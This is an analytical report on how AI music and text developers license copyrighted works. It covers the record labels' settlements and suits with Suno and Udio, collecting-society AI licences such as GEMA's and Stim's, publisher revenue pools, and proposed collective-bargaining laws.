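The major labels sued two makers of AI song generators, Suno and Udio, in June 2024. A year later, the labels were negotiating with both for licence fees and a small amount of equity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels in Talks to Settle Fights With AI Firms Udio, Suno* (2025).

Universal settled with Udio first, in October 2025, and agreed to license a new music platform. Warner followed in November with a deal that covers both its recordings and its songs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). That same week, Bloomberg Law's *Major Music Labels Strike Deals With New AI Streaming Service* (2025) reported that the start-up Klay had become the first AI music service with licences from all three major labels. Klay planned a streaming service that would let users remake existing songs. It is also developing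 a way to trace AI music back to the recordings it draws on.

Warner settled with Suno on November 25. The table shows where each label stood with the four companies in the autumn of 2026.

| AI company | Universal | Sony | Warner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klay | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Udio | Licence | Lawsuit | Licence |
| Suno | Lawsuit | Lawsuit | Licence |
| Stability AI | Partnership and shares | Shares | Partnership and shares |

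The terms that Warner and Suno have published don't include shares in Suno, though the contract itself is confidential. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told shareholders that the deal has "variable economics, enabling us to grow as our partners do". A payment that rises with Suno's revenue would give Warner some of the gains that shareholders get when a company grows, without the risk of holding shares that become worthless.

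A stake in Suno would have grown by a smaller percentage than the company's valuation. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that an earlier funding round valued Suno at about $500 million, and that it raised more than $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion. A 2% stake worth $10 million at the earlier price would have been worth about $100 million after the June round, allowing for dilution from the new shares. Any rounds in between would have reduced that figure further.

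Universal's and Sony's talks with Suno had stalled by April 2026, but accounts differ on why. AI Law Wiki's *News Major Labels Settle Suno Udio 2026* attributes the impasse to training fees and reported demands for equity. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno's licensing talks with major labels in limbo with 'no path forward'* cites a Financial Times report that the labels rejected Suno's model for distributing AI-generated music. The Financial Times had spoken to people who knew about the talks, so its account is probably more reliable, though the labels may have had both objections.

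### Downloads, consent and pay

Udio plans to make its new platform a "walled garden", where users can't download the songs they make. Suno still allows downloads, but under its deal with Warner it agreed to restrict them for free users and cap them for paying ones, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Downloads matter to the labels because users can upload AI songs to streaming services, where the songs compete for royalties. If AI songs took 1% of Universal's streaming revenue, the company would lose about €66 million a year at the rate of early 2026. A licence fee of a tenth of Suno's revenue would be $30 million a year, based on the annual rate of $300 million Suno had reached by February. A strict limit on downloads could therefore be worth more to a large label than the licence fee.

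Warner's artists can choose whether Suno may use their names, images, voices and compositions in new AI-generated music. The published terms don't clearly give them the same choice about training. CMS, a law firm, reports that Warner promised artists "full control" over the use of their identities and catalogues, which might include training. But a label that owns a recording can usually license it without the performer's consent unless their contract requires it. A singer on a 20-year-old Warner record may therefore be able to stop Suno from imitating their voice but not from training on the recording.

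Kyncl told Warner's staff in a September note that its artists and songwriters "will share in revenue" from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*. The note, as Axios reported it, gave no percentage. If Warner received 10% of Suno's $300 million in annual revenue and passed on a quarter of that, its artists and songwriters would share $7.5 million a year. An artist or songwriter who accounted for 0.001% of Warner's royalties would get $75.

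### Suno's licensed models

Suno released its v6 models on September 9, 2026, and said it would retire its older models the same day. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that the company had built v6 from scratch using licensed Warner music and data from its users. Suno is now adding music from the German company BMG and from participating artists at Believe, a distributor for independent musicians. Believe had refused to distribute songs made with Suno as recently as April, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*.

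Brody said the agreements include revenue sharing but would not give the terms. Suno still blocks requests for a song in the style of a named artist. A later stage, which Brody calls "phase two", is to include products that let fans remix the work of artists who agree to it and that pay those artists.

Brody said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) that the training data contains nothing from Universal or Sony. The user data doesn't include people's uploads either. Suno generates two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers.

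Universal and Sony sued Suno again nine days later. Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, reports that they accuse Suno of finding a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. Training on users' preferences may be one such way. If Suno collected those preferences from songs that its older models had generated, v6 could have learned indirectly from the recordings used to train those models. How much it learned this way would be very hard to measure.

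### Who can see Warner's contract

Universal and Sony asked the court for access to Warner's agreement with Suno, but magistrate judge Paul Levenson refused in April 2026. In *Order Regarding Discovery Disputes*, Levenson (2026) reasoned that settlements reveal little about the market for a right, and that disclosure could discourage other companies from settling.

The labels appealed to the trial judge. In UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Objection to the Magistrate Judge's April 6, 2026 Discovery Ruling* (2026), they argued that the contract was also a licence for future models. Suno had defended itself for nearly two years by saying that no workable market for training licences existed, before buying such a licence itself. The labels offered to accept a copy of the contract with the terms about past claims blacked out.

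Suno replied in May that it and Warner Music had made the deal under pressure from a lawsuit, and that the terms would give other labels "a strategic blueprint" for their own talks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away from UMG*. Suno is right that fear of losing in court may have distorted the price, but the licence is still evidence that an AI company can buy this kind of permission.

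Universal and Sony gave Suno copies of AI licences they had signed, to answer its claim that the labels were jointly refusing to deal with AI companies. They have seen less of Suno's deal with Warner. The union representing session musicians may see the AI contracts signed by its members' labels only if its own lawsuit goes ahead.

### The lawsuits that remain

Universal and Sony's first case against Suno covers 560 recordings, and their second covers more than 60,000. At the end of October, Suno asked the court to pause the second case until it had decided whether the training in the first was fair use. According to PayAuthors, the main motions in the first case are due by June 22, 2027, so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year.

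The second suit greatly increases the pressure on Suno. At the maximum damages of $150,000 per work, the 560 recordings in the first case could cost it $84 million. The 60,202 recordings listed in the second could cost $9 billion, well above the company's valuation. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, the recordings in the second case would cost $45 million. Suno admits taking training audio from YouTube but argues that this was fair use and that the labels are misusing their copyrights, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

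Sony is still suing Udio, which calls its copying "quintessential fair use". A judge refused to let Sony add more than 30,000 recordings to that case, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony then filed a second suit.

Many smaller rightsholders are suing Suno too. The music publisher Round Hill wants damages that it says could exceed $1 billion, and says it does not intend to settle. Another publisher, Reservoir, sued Suno and Anthropic in October, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). A proposed class action by independent artists survived Suno's attempt to have it dismissed. Collecting societies in Denmark and Canada have also sued, as GEMA did earlier in Germany.

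Signing licences hasn't stopped Warner from suing other developers. In August it joined Sony in a lawsuit against Anthropic.

### What musicians' groups want

Few of the musicians' organizations reject AI licences outright. "We're not anti-AI," Ron Gubitz, director of the advocacy group Music Artists Coalition, said in NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). The coalition supports an open letter asking that creators give informed consent, share in the value AI generates, and be able to see how companies authorize and manage the use of their work. The deals with Suno and Udio fall short on transparency because their financial terms are secret.

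The American Federation of Musicians, which represents session players, is suing Universal and Warner over the Suno and Udio deals. Its agreement with the labels requires them to notify the union of any "new use" of a recording and to negotiate payment for the musicians. The union argues that AI training is such a use.

Universal said it wanted to resolve the matter through negotiation, and Warner said it was "disappointed", according to Nyheter24's *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026). In court, the labels argued that the clause sets no rate for AI, so the union should raise the issue in contract talks. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) reports the union's reply that the labels sued Suno and Udio in the name of human creators, then claimed that those creators were owed nothing.

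The labels' argument seems weak on the duty to notify, which doesn't depend on a rate. It is stronger on payment, because a judge would have no agreed figure to award. If the case is dismissed, the musicians will have to bargain for AI payments from scratch.

Houghton also writes that the labels keep all the proceeds of their AI deals. Kyncl's note contradicts this for Warner's artists and songwriters. But session players usually earn a fee for each session and no royalties from the label, so they could receive none of a label's AI income even if the label shares it with its artists.

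### Disney and OpenAI

Hollywood's most prominent deal of this kind, between Disney and OpenAI, collapsed within four months. The companies announced it on December 11, 2025. A three-year licence would have let people use Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make short videos of more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters. The licence did not cover actors' faces or voices. Disney would also have invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received warrants to buy more shares.

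Investors had recently valued OpenAI at $500 billion, so Disney's $1 billion would have bought about 0.2% of it. The announcement did not give the number of warrants or their price. If they had allowed Disney to buy another $1 billion of shares at the same valuation, and OpenAI's value had then doubled without dilution, Disney would have gained $1 billion on its investment and $1 billion on the warrants. Disney paid for its shares, but OpenAI may have granted the warrants partly as payment for the use of Disney's characters.

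The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, objected that the agreement appeared to approve OpenAI's past use of its members' work. Writers and animators would have had no automatic right to a share of the licence income or the stock, because a studio normally owns what they create for it.

In March 2026 OpenAI said it was closing Sora, and Disney abandoned the investment before the companies had completed the share purchase or exchanged any money. If Disney had already bought the shares, it would have kept them when Sora closed, whereas a royalty on Sora's videos would have ended with the product.

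### Whether the licences favour companies that have them

A streaming service needs every major label because subscribers want particular songs. Suno launched v6 without Universal or Sony, which suggests that a song generator doesn't need them all. Someone who asks for a new country song may not care which singers the model learned from. For training, one large catalogue can partly replace another, so a start-up that Universal turns down could try Warner or BMG.

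Remix services are more like streaming, because a fan who wants to rework a Taylor Swift song needs that song. Klay's three licences therefore give it an advantage over any newcomer with only one or two. Suno will face the same disadvantage in its second phase, when it could offer remixes of Warner's artists but not Universal's or Sony's.

Suno accuses the labels of "anticompetitive activities that extend an unlawful monopoly" over music. Levenson was sceptical because the AI licences that Universal and Sony had already signed were strong evidence against an "anti-AI blockade". These licences are good evidence against a total boycott, but they don't show whether the labels treat applicants fairly, since labels can license some companies and refuse others.

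Suno also alleges that the labels use their catalogues to make streaming services accept terms against AI music. If services agreed to block songs from unlicensed generators, those generators would lose much of their appeal to people who want to publish their songs. Suno has subpoenaed Apple about its talks with Universal and Sony, and about whether Apple has ever considered running Apple Music without either label, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to make Apple sit for a deposition* (2026). Levenson had already refused to let Suno search the labels' own records on the subject, calling Suno's theory "factually unsupported".

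The record labels' shares in Stability AI probably give them little reason to charge its rivals more for licenses, unless the stakes are larger than a few percent. Outsiders cannot check this because the size of the stakes is secret.

Newcomers may find it harder to do what Suno did, which was to train on unlicensed music, build a business on the results, and then buy a licence from a major label. A start-up that asks permission first has to negotiate before it has any revenue. If it trains without permission, it now risks a lawsuit like the second case against Suno, and few investors would give it $400 million to fight one.

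## Voluntary royalty pools for AI use: collecting societies and web publishers

An AI company that wants permission before it trains would save months if one organization could license a whole catalogue to it. Collecting societies such as Germany's GEMA and Sweden's Stim already license music to radio stations and concert venues, so they have members, contracts and payment systems. Web publishers have had no comparable organizations, so their new collectives must recruit members and then find AI developers willing to pay.

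### GEMA's 30%

GEMA represents more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and music publishers. In September 2024 it introduced what it calls the first licence for generative AI from any collecting society. According to GEMA's *Two components*, a company that offers a generative AI service in Germany owes 30% of all "net income" its model or system generates, wherever the training took place.

By "net income", GEMA apparently means revenue after deductions such as sales tax, since its examples are subscription fees and other revenue from AI output. In accounting, the term means profit. A young company that takes in €10 million from German subscribers and spends €12 million serving them would owe €3 million if the royalty were based on revenue, but nothing if it were based on profit. GEMA also asks for a minimum royalty tied to the amount of music the service produces, so a company that gives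 songs away to attract users would still have to pay.

A second part of the licence covers later use of the songs. If a café plays an AI song or a user uploads it to a streaming platform, GEMA wants at least the share that a human-written song would have earned. It argues that AI songs contain protected elements of the works used in training. This is easier to show when a song copies a chorus than when it doesn't resemble any particular work.

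GEMA's 30% rate is high compared with earlier music licences. Pandora paid ASCAP and BMI a combined total of less than 5% of its revenue. GEMA argues that training is among the most intensive uses of a song. GEMA licenses songs but not recordings, so a company that trains on recordings would also have to pay the labels. If they also asked for 30%, the company would owe 60% of its revenue, almost as large a share as Google would have paid under the rejected books settlement.

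Even a 30% share of revenue might bring the average songwriter little money. If Suno earned a tenth of its $300 million annual revenue in Germany, GEMA would collect $9 million a year at that rate. This would be $90 for each of 100,000 members, before GEMA deducts its costs or pays the foreign songwriters it also represents.

GEMA has not named any company that has taken this licence. It also sells PLAI, a package of recordings, data and rights for tools that analyse or transcribe music rather than generate it. GEMA points out that these tools don't compete with the songs they are trained on, so its members have less to lose from them.

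### Stim's licence, one model at a time

Stim launched its AI licence in September 2025. The first licensee, and the only one publicly known, is Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets fans and creators make AI-generated compositions (Desmarais, 2025, *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*). Other companies that meet Stim's criteria can apply, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden’s STIM has launched the world’s first AI license*.

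The licence covers one version of a model. A developer that wants to retrain the model needs a new licence, which gives Stim another chance to bargain. Users may put the songs they generate on streaming services, but use in films, television, radio and large advertising campaigns requires a separate agreement. Stim's *License for AI services* says that the first version of the licence also includes recordings from a selected catalogue. The developer doesn't have to negotiate with a record label for that music.

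Under Stim's licence, rightsholders divide an initial fee that depends on how many of their works the developer uses and the size of its business, according to *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*. They also receive shares of the revenue from the AI service and from the songs it generates, but Stim has not published the percentages. The developer must use an approved attribution company, which estimates how much each work influenced each new song. The approved software, from the Swedish start-up Sureel, has to run while the model is training, so the licence does not help rightsholders collect from the models that Suno and Udio trained without the software.

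Licensees must also ensure that AI songs don't erode the royalty pool that pays for conventional music. It is hard to see how Songfox could guarantee this once its users put their songs on streaming services.

In May 2026 Stim's members voted to make AI a separate category of rights. Since June 1, Stim (2026) has managed this category for every member who hasn't withdrawn it, but a work can enter an AI licence only after its creator approves it. This gives songwriters unusually strong protection and also weakens the main attraction of a pool, which is that a buyer gets everything at once. If a tenth of members each approved half of their songs, and those members were typical, Stim could license only 5% of its repertoire. An established society may therefore have to sign creators up for AI licensing almost from scratch.

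The licence would have to become much larger to make up for the losses Stim fears. Stim's *Annual report 2025* puts its total revenue at 3.07 billion Swedish kronor and gives no separate figure for AI. The society has warned that AI could take up to 24% of music creators' income by 2028. If Stim's own revenue fell by that much, it would lose about 740 million kronor a year. At GEMA's rate of 30%, AI companies would together need about 2.5 billion kronor in annual revenue from Stim's music to replace that amount. The warning comes from an organization that sells AI licences, and the real loss may be much smaller.

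### What GEMA has won in court

While Stim looked for customers, GEMA sued two companies that had not taken a licence. In November 2025 Munich Regional Court I ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics. The judges held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, and that showing them to a user makes another copy (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). They found that Europe's text and data mining exception covers preparing training data but not the training itself. OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before a higher court in Munich.

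The case against Suno concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA says in *Court rules in favour of music creators* that Suno had ignored repeated requests to license the works, and that simple prompts could produce near-copies of them. Suno blamed its users' prompts for the output, according to CMS. Suno also argued that American fair use covered the training and that a German court had no power to decide otherwise.

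On July 31, 2026, the court largely sided with GEMA. It ordered Suno to stop copying the songs and training on them, to disclose the revenue connected with the infringements, and to pay damages, which the court has not yet set. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* noted that the judgment was not yet enforceable. Suno said it disagreed and was considering an appeal, according to Colliander's *Tysk dom mot AI-musik kan få globala konsekvenser* (2026).

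For a national society, the ruling on jurisdiction may be worth more than the damages. A company will normally pay no more to stay in a country than the profit it makes there. If Suno earned $30 million in Germany and kept $12 million after other costs, it could afford to pay GEMA $9 million. But if the labels wanted another $9 million, Suno would do better to block German users. The Munich court made it harder to avoid paying this way by also ruling on training done in the United States. Colliander explains that the court relied on a special rule in Germany's law on collecting societies, which lets GEMA sue at home but would not have been available to a songwriter suing alone.

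It is still unclear how much bargaining power this gives GEMA. Neither ruling has led to an announced licence. The damages may be small, because the case covered only six songs, and for one of them, part of the order protected only the refrain (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). Suno could filter out those songs. It also retired its older models in September, so GEMA may have to show that the new ones still reproduce its members' music. The revenue figures could be more useful, since GEMA would learn what its repertoire is worth to at least one AI company.

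The EU's highest court could also undercut the Munich ruling. If it follows Advocate General Szpunar's advice that the text and data mining exception generally covers training language models, GEMA would have to rely more on works whose owners have reserved their rights and on songs that a model reproduces. American judges may disagree with a German court about what fair use permits.

The same uncertainty affects societies that prefer to negotiate. *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026), by a legal adviser in Finland's finance ministry, examines whether Nordic societies comply with EU rules on collective licensing when they extend their AI licences to uses that the law already allows. In Still's view, AI companies clearly need permission to include protected works in their output, but clearly don't need it for uses that an exception plainly covers. If a €100,000 licence covers both kinds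 of use, part of the price may be for uses that the buyer could have made for free.

### Licences for offices and licences for training

Publishers of books, magazines and journals have pooled their photocopying rights for decades, and their collecting societies now sell AI rights too. Some licences cover only a company's internal use. Since July 2024, the US Copyright Clearance Center's annual licence for businesses has let employees use licensed articles with AI systems, provided the results stay inside the company. For example, a drug maker could have a chatbot summarise medical journals for its chemists. In 2025 the Center announced a separate licence for training AI systems that people outside the company can use.

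A licence to use articles with AI inside an office is much easier to sell than a licence to train a public chatbot. Many buyers already pay for the right to copy articles, and a summary that stays in the office does little harm to a journal's other sales. A public chatbot might replace those sales everywhere, so publishers will want far more for a training licence. The developer may also believe that fair use lets it train for free. Income from office licences is therefore a poor guide to what a training pool could earn.

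In Britain, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), a non-profit owned by four publishers' associations, launched a scheme in March 2026 that covers both training and retrieval. The Copyright Licensing Agency has built an online store where AI companies can get the texts for a fee. *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that publishers have to opt in and supply their own content. At the launch, the Agency was only in early talks with AI companies.

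Tom West, the chief executive of PLS, said large developers would buy licences because they want legal certainty, they need human writing as the web fills up with poor material, and more websites are blocking their bots. PLS sells licences, so it has a reason to sound confident. But the last of West's reasons doesn't depend on how courts rule. A developer that may legally train on a specialist magazine still has to obtain the text, and it might pay for clean files from thousands of publishers in one place.

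The British scheme won't cover everything either. Some magazine publishers license their work through another body, NLA Media Access, which was considering its own AI scheme. A developer that wanted all the magazines might need licences from both bodies.

### How the RSL Collective is meant to work

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a non-profit that Doug Leeds, a former head of Ask.com, founded with Eckart Walther, who helped create the RSS format for web feeds. It offers publishers a standard way to post their terms and, since September 2025, a collecting society called the RSL Collective. The plan has five steps:

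1. A publisher adds licensing terms to its robots.txt file, where websites leave instructions for visiting bots. It can ask for a fee each time a bot fetches a page or each time an AI system uses the page in an answer.
2. In its RSL file, the publisher can also declare that it is joining the Collective. Membership is free and non-exclusive.
3. The Collective negotiates one blanket licence with each AI company. Members can withhold particular content or stay out of a particular deal.
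4. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver web pages for many publishers, use the standard to check visiting bots.
5. The AI company pays the Collective, which keeps a percentage for its costs and passes the rest to the publishers.

Whether a publisher charges per visit or per answer can matter more than the price. If a bot fetches a recipe once and an AI system uses it in 10,000 answers, a fee of one cent per visit earns the publisher one cent, while a fee of a hundredth of a cent per answer earns it a dollar. But a publisher can count visits to its own website, whereas only the AI company knows how many answers used the recipe.

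The Collective recruited quickly. It had just over 50 partners in the autumn of 2025, according to Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content*. In 2026 Leeds told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, that it had about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian, the Associated Press and Reddit. Joining costs nothing, and a member can leave the next month. Eric Aledort of the Arena Group, a magazine publisher, told Digiday it "seemed crazy to say no", but acknowledged that the effort might achieve little if nobody could make AI companies comply.

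RSL chose to build its membership before approaching AI companies. It hoped to publish a licence by the end of 2025, but members were still reviewing the plan when the Reuters Institute described it as not yet active. In April 2026 John Boyden, RSL's head of partnerships, said that most publishers' compensation from AI was "effectively zero" and that RSL would get paid when publishers did (Veseling, 2026, *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*).

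Boyden also described AI licensing as a $100 billion opportunity for publishers. RSL hopes to collect a percentage of AI companies' revenue. At 5%, those companies would need $2 trillion in revenue to pay publishers $100 billion.

Leeds compares the Collective to ASCAP, but ASCAP became powerful only after suing businesses that didn't pay. RSL leaves enforcement to courts, governments and the companies that can block bots. Publishers can list a price in a robots.txt file, but the file cannot stop a bot whose owner ignores it.

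### Two companies that share half

Some smaller AI companies have agreed to pay because their products depend on licensed articles. ProRata makes a search box that publishers put on their websites to answer readers' questions using only licensed material. It has agreements with more than 200 partners, who own almost 1,500 publications, and over 150 of those had installed the box, according to the Reuters Institute. ProRata gives half of the box's advertising revenue to the publishers whose articles were used in the answer.

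If an advertisement earns two cents and a magazine supplied 40% of the answer, the magazine gets 0.4 cents. A million such answers would bring it $4,000. The magazine is paid even when the reader asked the question on a competitor's website.

Bria, a start-up that began with image models trained on licensed pictures, made a similar agreement with the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association with 2,200 members. Bria supplies articles for businesses' AI systems that look up facts, such as a bank's assistant that summarises market news. It splits the revenue equally with the publishers, according to Digiday's *News/Media Alliance signs AI licensing deal to unlock recurring RAG revenue*. The Alliance and Bria wrote a template contract together, but each publisher decides whether to sign it and what to include.

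Publishers have little way to check how much they are said to have contributed, because Bria's own software makes the estimates and neither Bria nor the Alliance would name the clients. The Alliance helped to write the terms, which its head, Danielle Coffey, called "very fair".

A 50% share can be worth less than GEMA's 30% if the company earns little. Half of $2 million, divided equally among 2,200 publishers, would be about $450 each. A 1% share of a developer's $10 billion would be $100 million, or more than $45,000 each.

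### Who has signed

The table lists the AI companies publicly known to have signed with each group. One of the groups is DPCMO, a Danish publishers' society that licenses articles on behalf of almost all of Denmark's news industry.

| Group | Price | AI companies named |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA (generative AI licence) | 30% of net income, with a minimum | None |
| Stim | Fee plus undisclosed revenue shares | Songfox |
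| PLS scheme | Undisclosed fee | None at launch, March 2026 |
| RSL Collective | Planned share of revenue | None by April 2026 |
| DPCMO | Undisclosed | ProRata |
| News/Media Alliance | Half of revenue | ProRata, Bria |

The named companies are small firms that sell licensed content as part of the product, so a licence helps them attract customers. None of them makes a leading general-purpose model. A company such as OpenAI, which already has a popular chatbot, has less to gain from advertising that it paid its sources.

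### Why a developer may pay a few publishers and refuse the pool

Large developers usually license news from one publisher at a time. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent more than a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

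A direct deal gives the developer access to a well-known archive and avoids the risk of a lawsuit from a company that could afford one. The price can also stay secret, whereas a pool licence would set a price for everyone.

Direct deals can also make the rest of the pool cheaper. For example, five large publishers and 1,000 small ones might hold articles that would together add $100 million a year to a developer's profits. The five large ones alone would add $80 million, because much of what the small ones publish covers the same events. If the two sides in any negotiation split the gain equally, a pool of all 1,005 would get $50 million. It might pay $30 million to the large publishers and $20 million to the small ones.

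Now the developer offers the large publishers $35 million to deal with it directly. They accept, because that is $5 million more than the pool would pay them. Once the developer has licensed the large publishers' articles, the small publishers can add only $20 million to its profits, and their half of that is $10 million. The developer has saved $5 million, and the average small publisher's income has fallen from $20,000 to $10,000.

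The pool could try to keep its large members by giving them more. But the developer could raise its offer to $40 million before the pool became the cheaper choice. To match that, the pool would have to leave its small members with the $10 million they would get on their own. ASCAP faced similar pressure in 2011, when it changed its internet licensing rules to stop EMI from leaving.

This strategy works only if the large publishers' articles can replace most of the small publishers' articles. If the large publishers' articles added just $40 million on their own, the small publishers would add the other $60 million and could ask for $30 million. The developer would then pay $65 million in total, so it would do better to buy from the pool. A pool of specialist publications, each covering something the big newspapers don't, is therefore harder to break up than a pool of general news sites.

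RSL's flexible terms make it easy for members to defect by making their own deals with AI developers. Veseling quotes Boyden as saying that members who can get a better deal directly "should do that". The Associated Press and Reddit both belong to RSL and have both licensed their material to AI developers directly. A developer that already has this material loses less if the Collective refuses to license the rest. Exclusive membership would prevent such deals, but large publishers might then refuse to join, and competition authorities might object.

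Denmark's publishers have stayed together in DPCMO, which negotiates for private newspapers and the public broadcaster. No Danish news organization had a deal with OpenAI when the Reuters Institute described the arrangement. The society has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three other search engines for the snippets in their results, but not with most large generative AI companies. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that OpenAI and Google don't deny training on Danish articles but won't pay for them. In February 2026, DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI.

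The biggest Danish publisher has probably given up the most, because OpenAI might otherwise have chosen it for a direct deal. In return, OpenAI cannot license one Danish newspaper and ignore the others. But Denmark has only about six million people, so OpenAI may lose little by waiting for the court.

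## Laws that would permit or require pooled licensing

Voluntary pools have so far signed only small AI companies, so some legislators and scholars want laws that support pooled licensing. The mildest proposals would let creators bargain together without breaking antitrust law. Stronger ones would extend a collecting society's licence to works by people who never joined it, or take away creators' right to refuse a licence. A levy would charge AI companies without licensing any particular work.

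| Design | Whose work it covers | Can a creator refuse? | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust exemption | Creators who join | Yes, alone or together | The two sides |
| Extended collective licence | Members, and non-members who don't opt out | Yes, by opting out | Usually the two sides |
| Compulsory licence | Everyone's | No | A public body |
| Levy | No particular works | No | Legislators or a public body |

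### Why independent creators risk a lawsuit

American antitrust law treats an independent musician as a small business. Employees can form a union and strike, but competing businesses that agree on a price can face criminal charges. Customers they overcharge can also sue for three times the loss. Being small or badly paid is no defence. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., agreed to refuse new cases until the city raised their hourly pay. The city gave in within two weeks, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal per se.

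If 10,000 musicians agreed to withhold their songs from Suno until it paid each of them $100, a court might treat that as the same kind of boycott. ASCAP and BMI have a better defence because they offer a blanket licence and leave their members free to make their own deals. A new society with the same safeguards might well win in court, but few musicians could afford the litigation.

### The Protect Working Musicians Act

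The U.S. Congress' *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill dated June 10, would remove this risk for some musicians by letting them negotiate as a group with large streaming services and AI companies, and jointly refuse to license their music. Its main sponsor is Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina. Supporters include the American Federation of Musicians, the Authors Guild and the National Music Publishers' Association, according to her office's *Congresswoman Ross Introduces Legislation to Support Independent Musicians and Ensure Fair Negotiations* (2026).

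Musicians and companies qualify if they own the copyright in at least one song or recording and earned less than $1 million from licensing such copyrights in the previous year. A label or publisher that earned more can still qualify if it counts as a small business, which federal rules limit to several hundred employees. A session player who owns no copyrights can't join, and neither can a singer whose label owns all the recordings, unless the singer also owns songs. The bill doesn't cover novelists or photographers.

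Musicians can bargain jointly with a streaming service only if it has more than $100 million in annual revenue from distributing music. AI companies have no such minimum, so 10,000 musicians could jointly refuse to license their music to a start-up with five employees. The start-up could still buy music from someone else, because nobody has to join the group. Negotiating once with many musicians might also save it months.

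The talks must cover more than price and must treat similar musicians alike. Another condition, which looks like a drafting mistake, allows only the musicians and a large streaming service to take part in the talks and doesn't mention AI companies. Under a literal reading, musicians could jointly refuse to license an AI company but might lose their protection as soon as they negotiated with it. The same wording could exclude a collecting society that negotiates for them.

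Even if Congress corrects this, the musicians may have little bargaining power, because an AI developer with a licence from Warner might be able to ignore 10,000 of them. Like specialist publishers, they would do best by offering something the big catalogues lack.

### Bargaining over something developers may take for free

In March 2026, the White House suggested that Congress consider allowing creators to bargain jointly with AI providers, but it wanted any such law to leave open "when or whether such licensing is required". The administration believes that training on copyrighted works is lawful, but it would let the courts decide and asked Congress not to interfere. Creators could therefore gain the right to bargain together around the same time that courts rule they can't charge for training.

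If developers could train on creators' work without permission, creators would have only extras such as clean files to sell. Suppose the music of 10,000 musicians would add $20 million to a developer's profits, and the extras alone would add $1 million. If the musicians and the developer split the gain equally, each musician gets $1,000 when training requires permission but only $50 when it doesn't.

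An exemption could still help creators whose material a chatbot has to fetch repeatedly, or performers who license their voices. It would also already be in place if courts later ruled against AI developers.

The US Copyright Office took a more favourable view of creators' rights in its May 2025 report on AI training, but it released only a "pre-publication" version. Its head, Shira Perlmutter, has stressed that she was dismissed the next day, so new leaders might not adopt the report, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025).

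The US Copyright Office expected voluntary collective licensing to be adequate. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, the Office acknowledged that licensing the full range of works needed for a large model would be difficult, but it called compulsory licences a serious departure from owners' rights and would consider them only where the market had clearly failed. For types of work where voluntary licensing proved unworkable, it suggested considering extended collective licences, which also cover rights holders who are not members of the licensing organisation.

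The Copyright Office thought collective licensing was not anticompetitive in itself, provided there were safeguards such as the freedom to license directly. It encouraged the Justice Department to give antitrust guidance, including on whether an antitrust exemption would help. Guidance would reassure creators about the department's own enforcement plans, but it wouldn't stop an AI company from suing them.

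### Covering non-members unless they opt out

The Nordic countries have used extended collective licences since the early 1960s, at first for music and literature on the radio. A society that represents a substantial share of the creators in a field negotiates a licence with a user. The law then extends the licence to creators in that field who never joined. These non-members have the same right to payment as members, and under most of these licences they can opt out. The rejected Google Books settlement would have covered missing copyright owners in a similar way.

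Norway's National Library used this method to put most of the country's twentieth-century books online for readers in Norway. Under a 2012 agreement with Kopinor, the society for authors and publishers, the library paid about a third of a krone per page each year. A 200-page book brought in about 66 kroner a year, and 250,000 such books would bring in 16.5 million. The library didn't have to find each book's owner, and authors who objected could have their books taken down.

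An AI developer can't take a book out of a trained model in the same way. Opting out would protect a work only from future training, so creators would need to hear about the licence before training began. A novelist who found out a year later would be paid for a use she didn't want and couldn't end.

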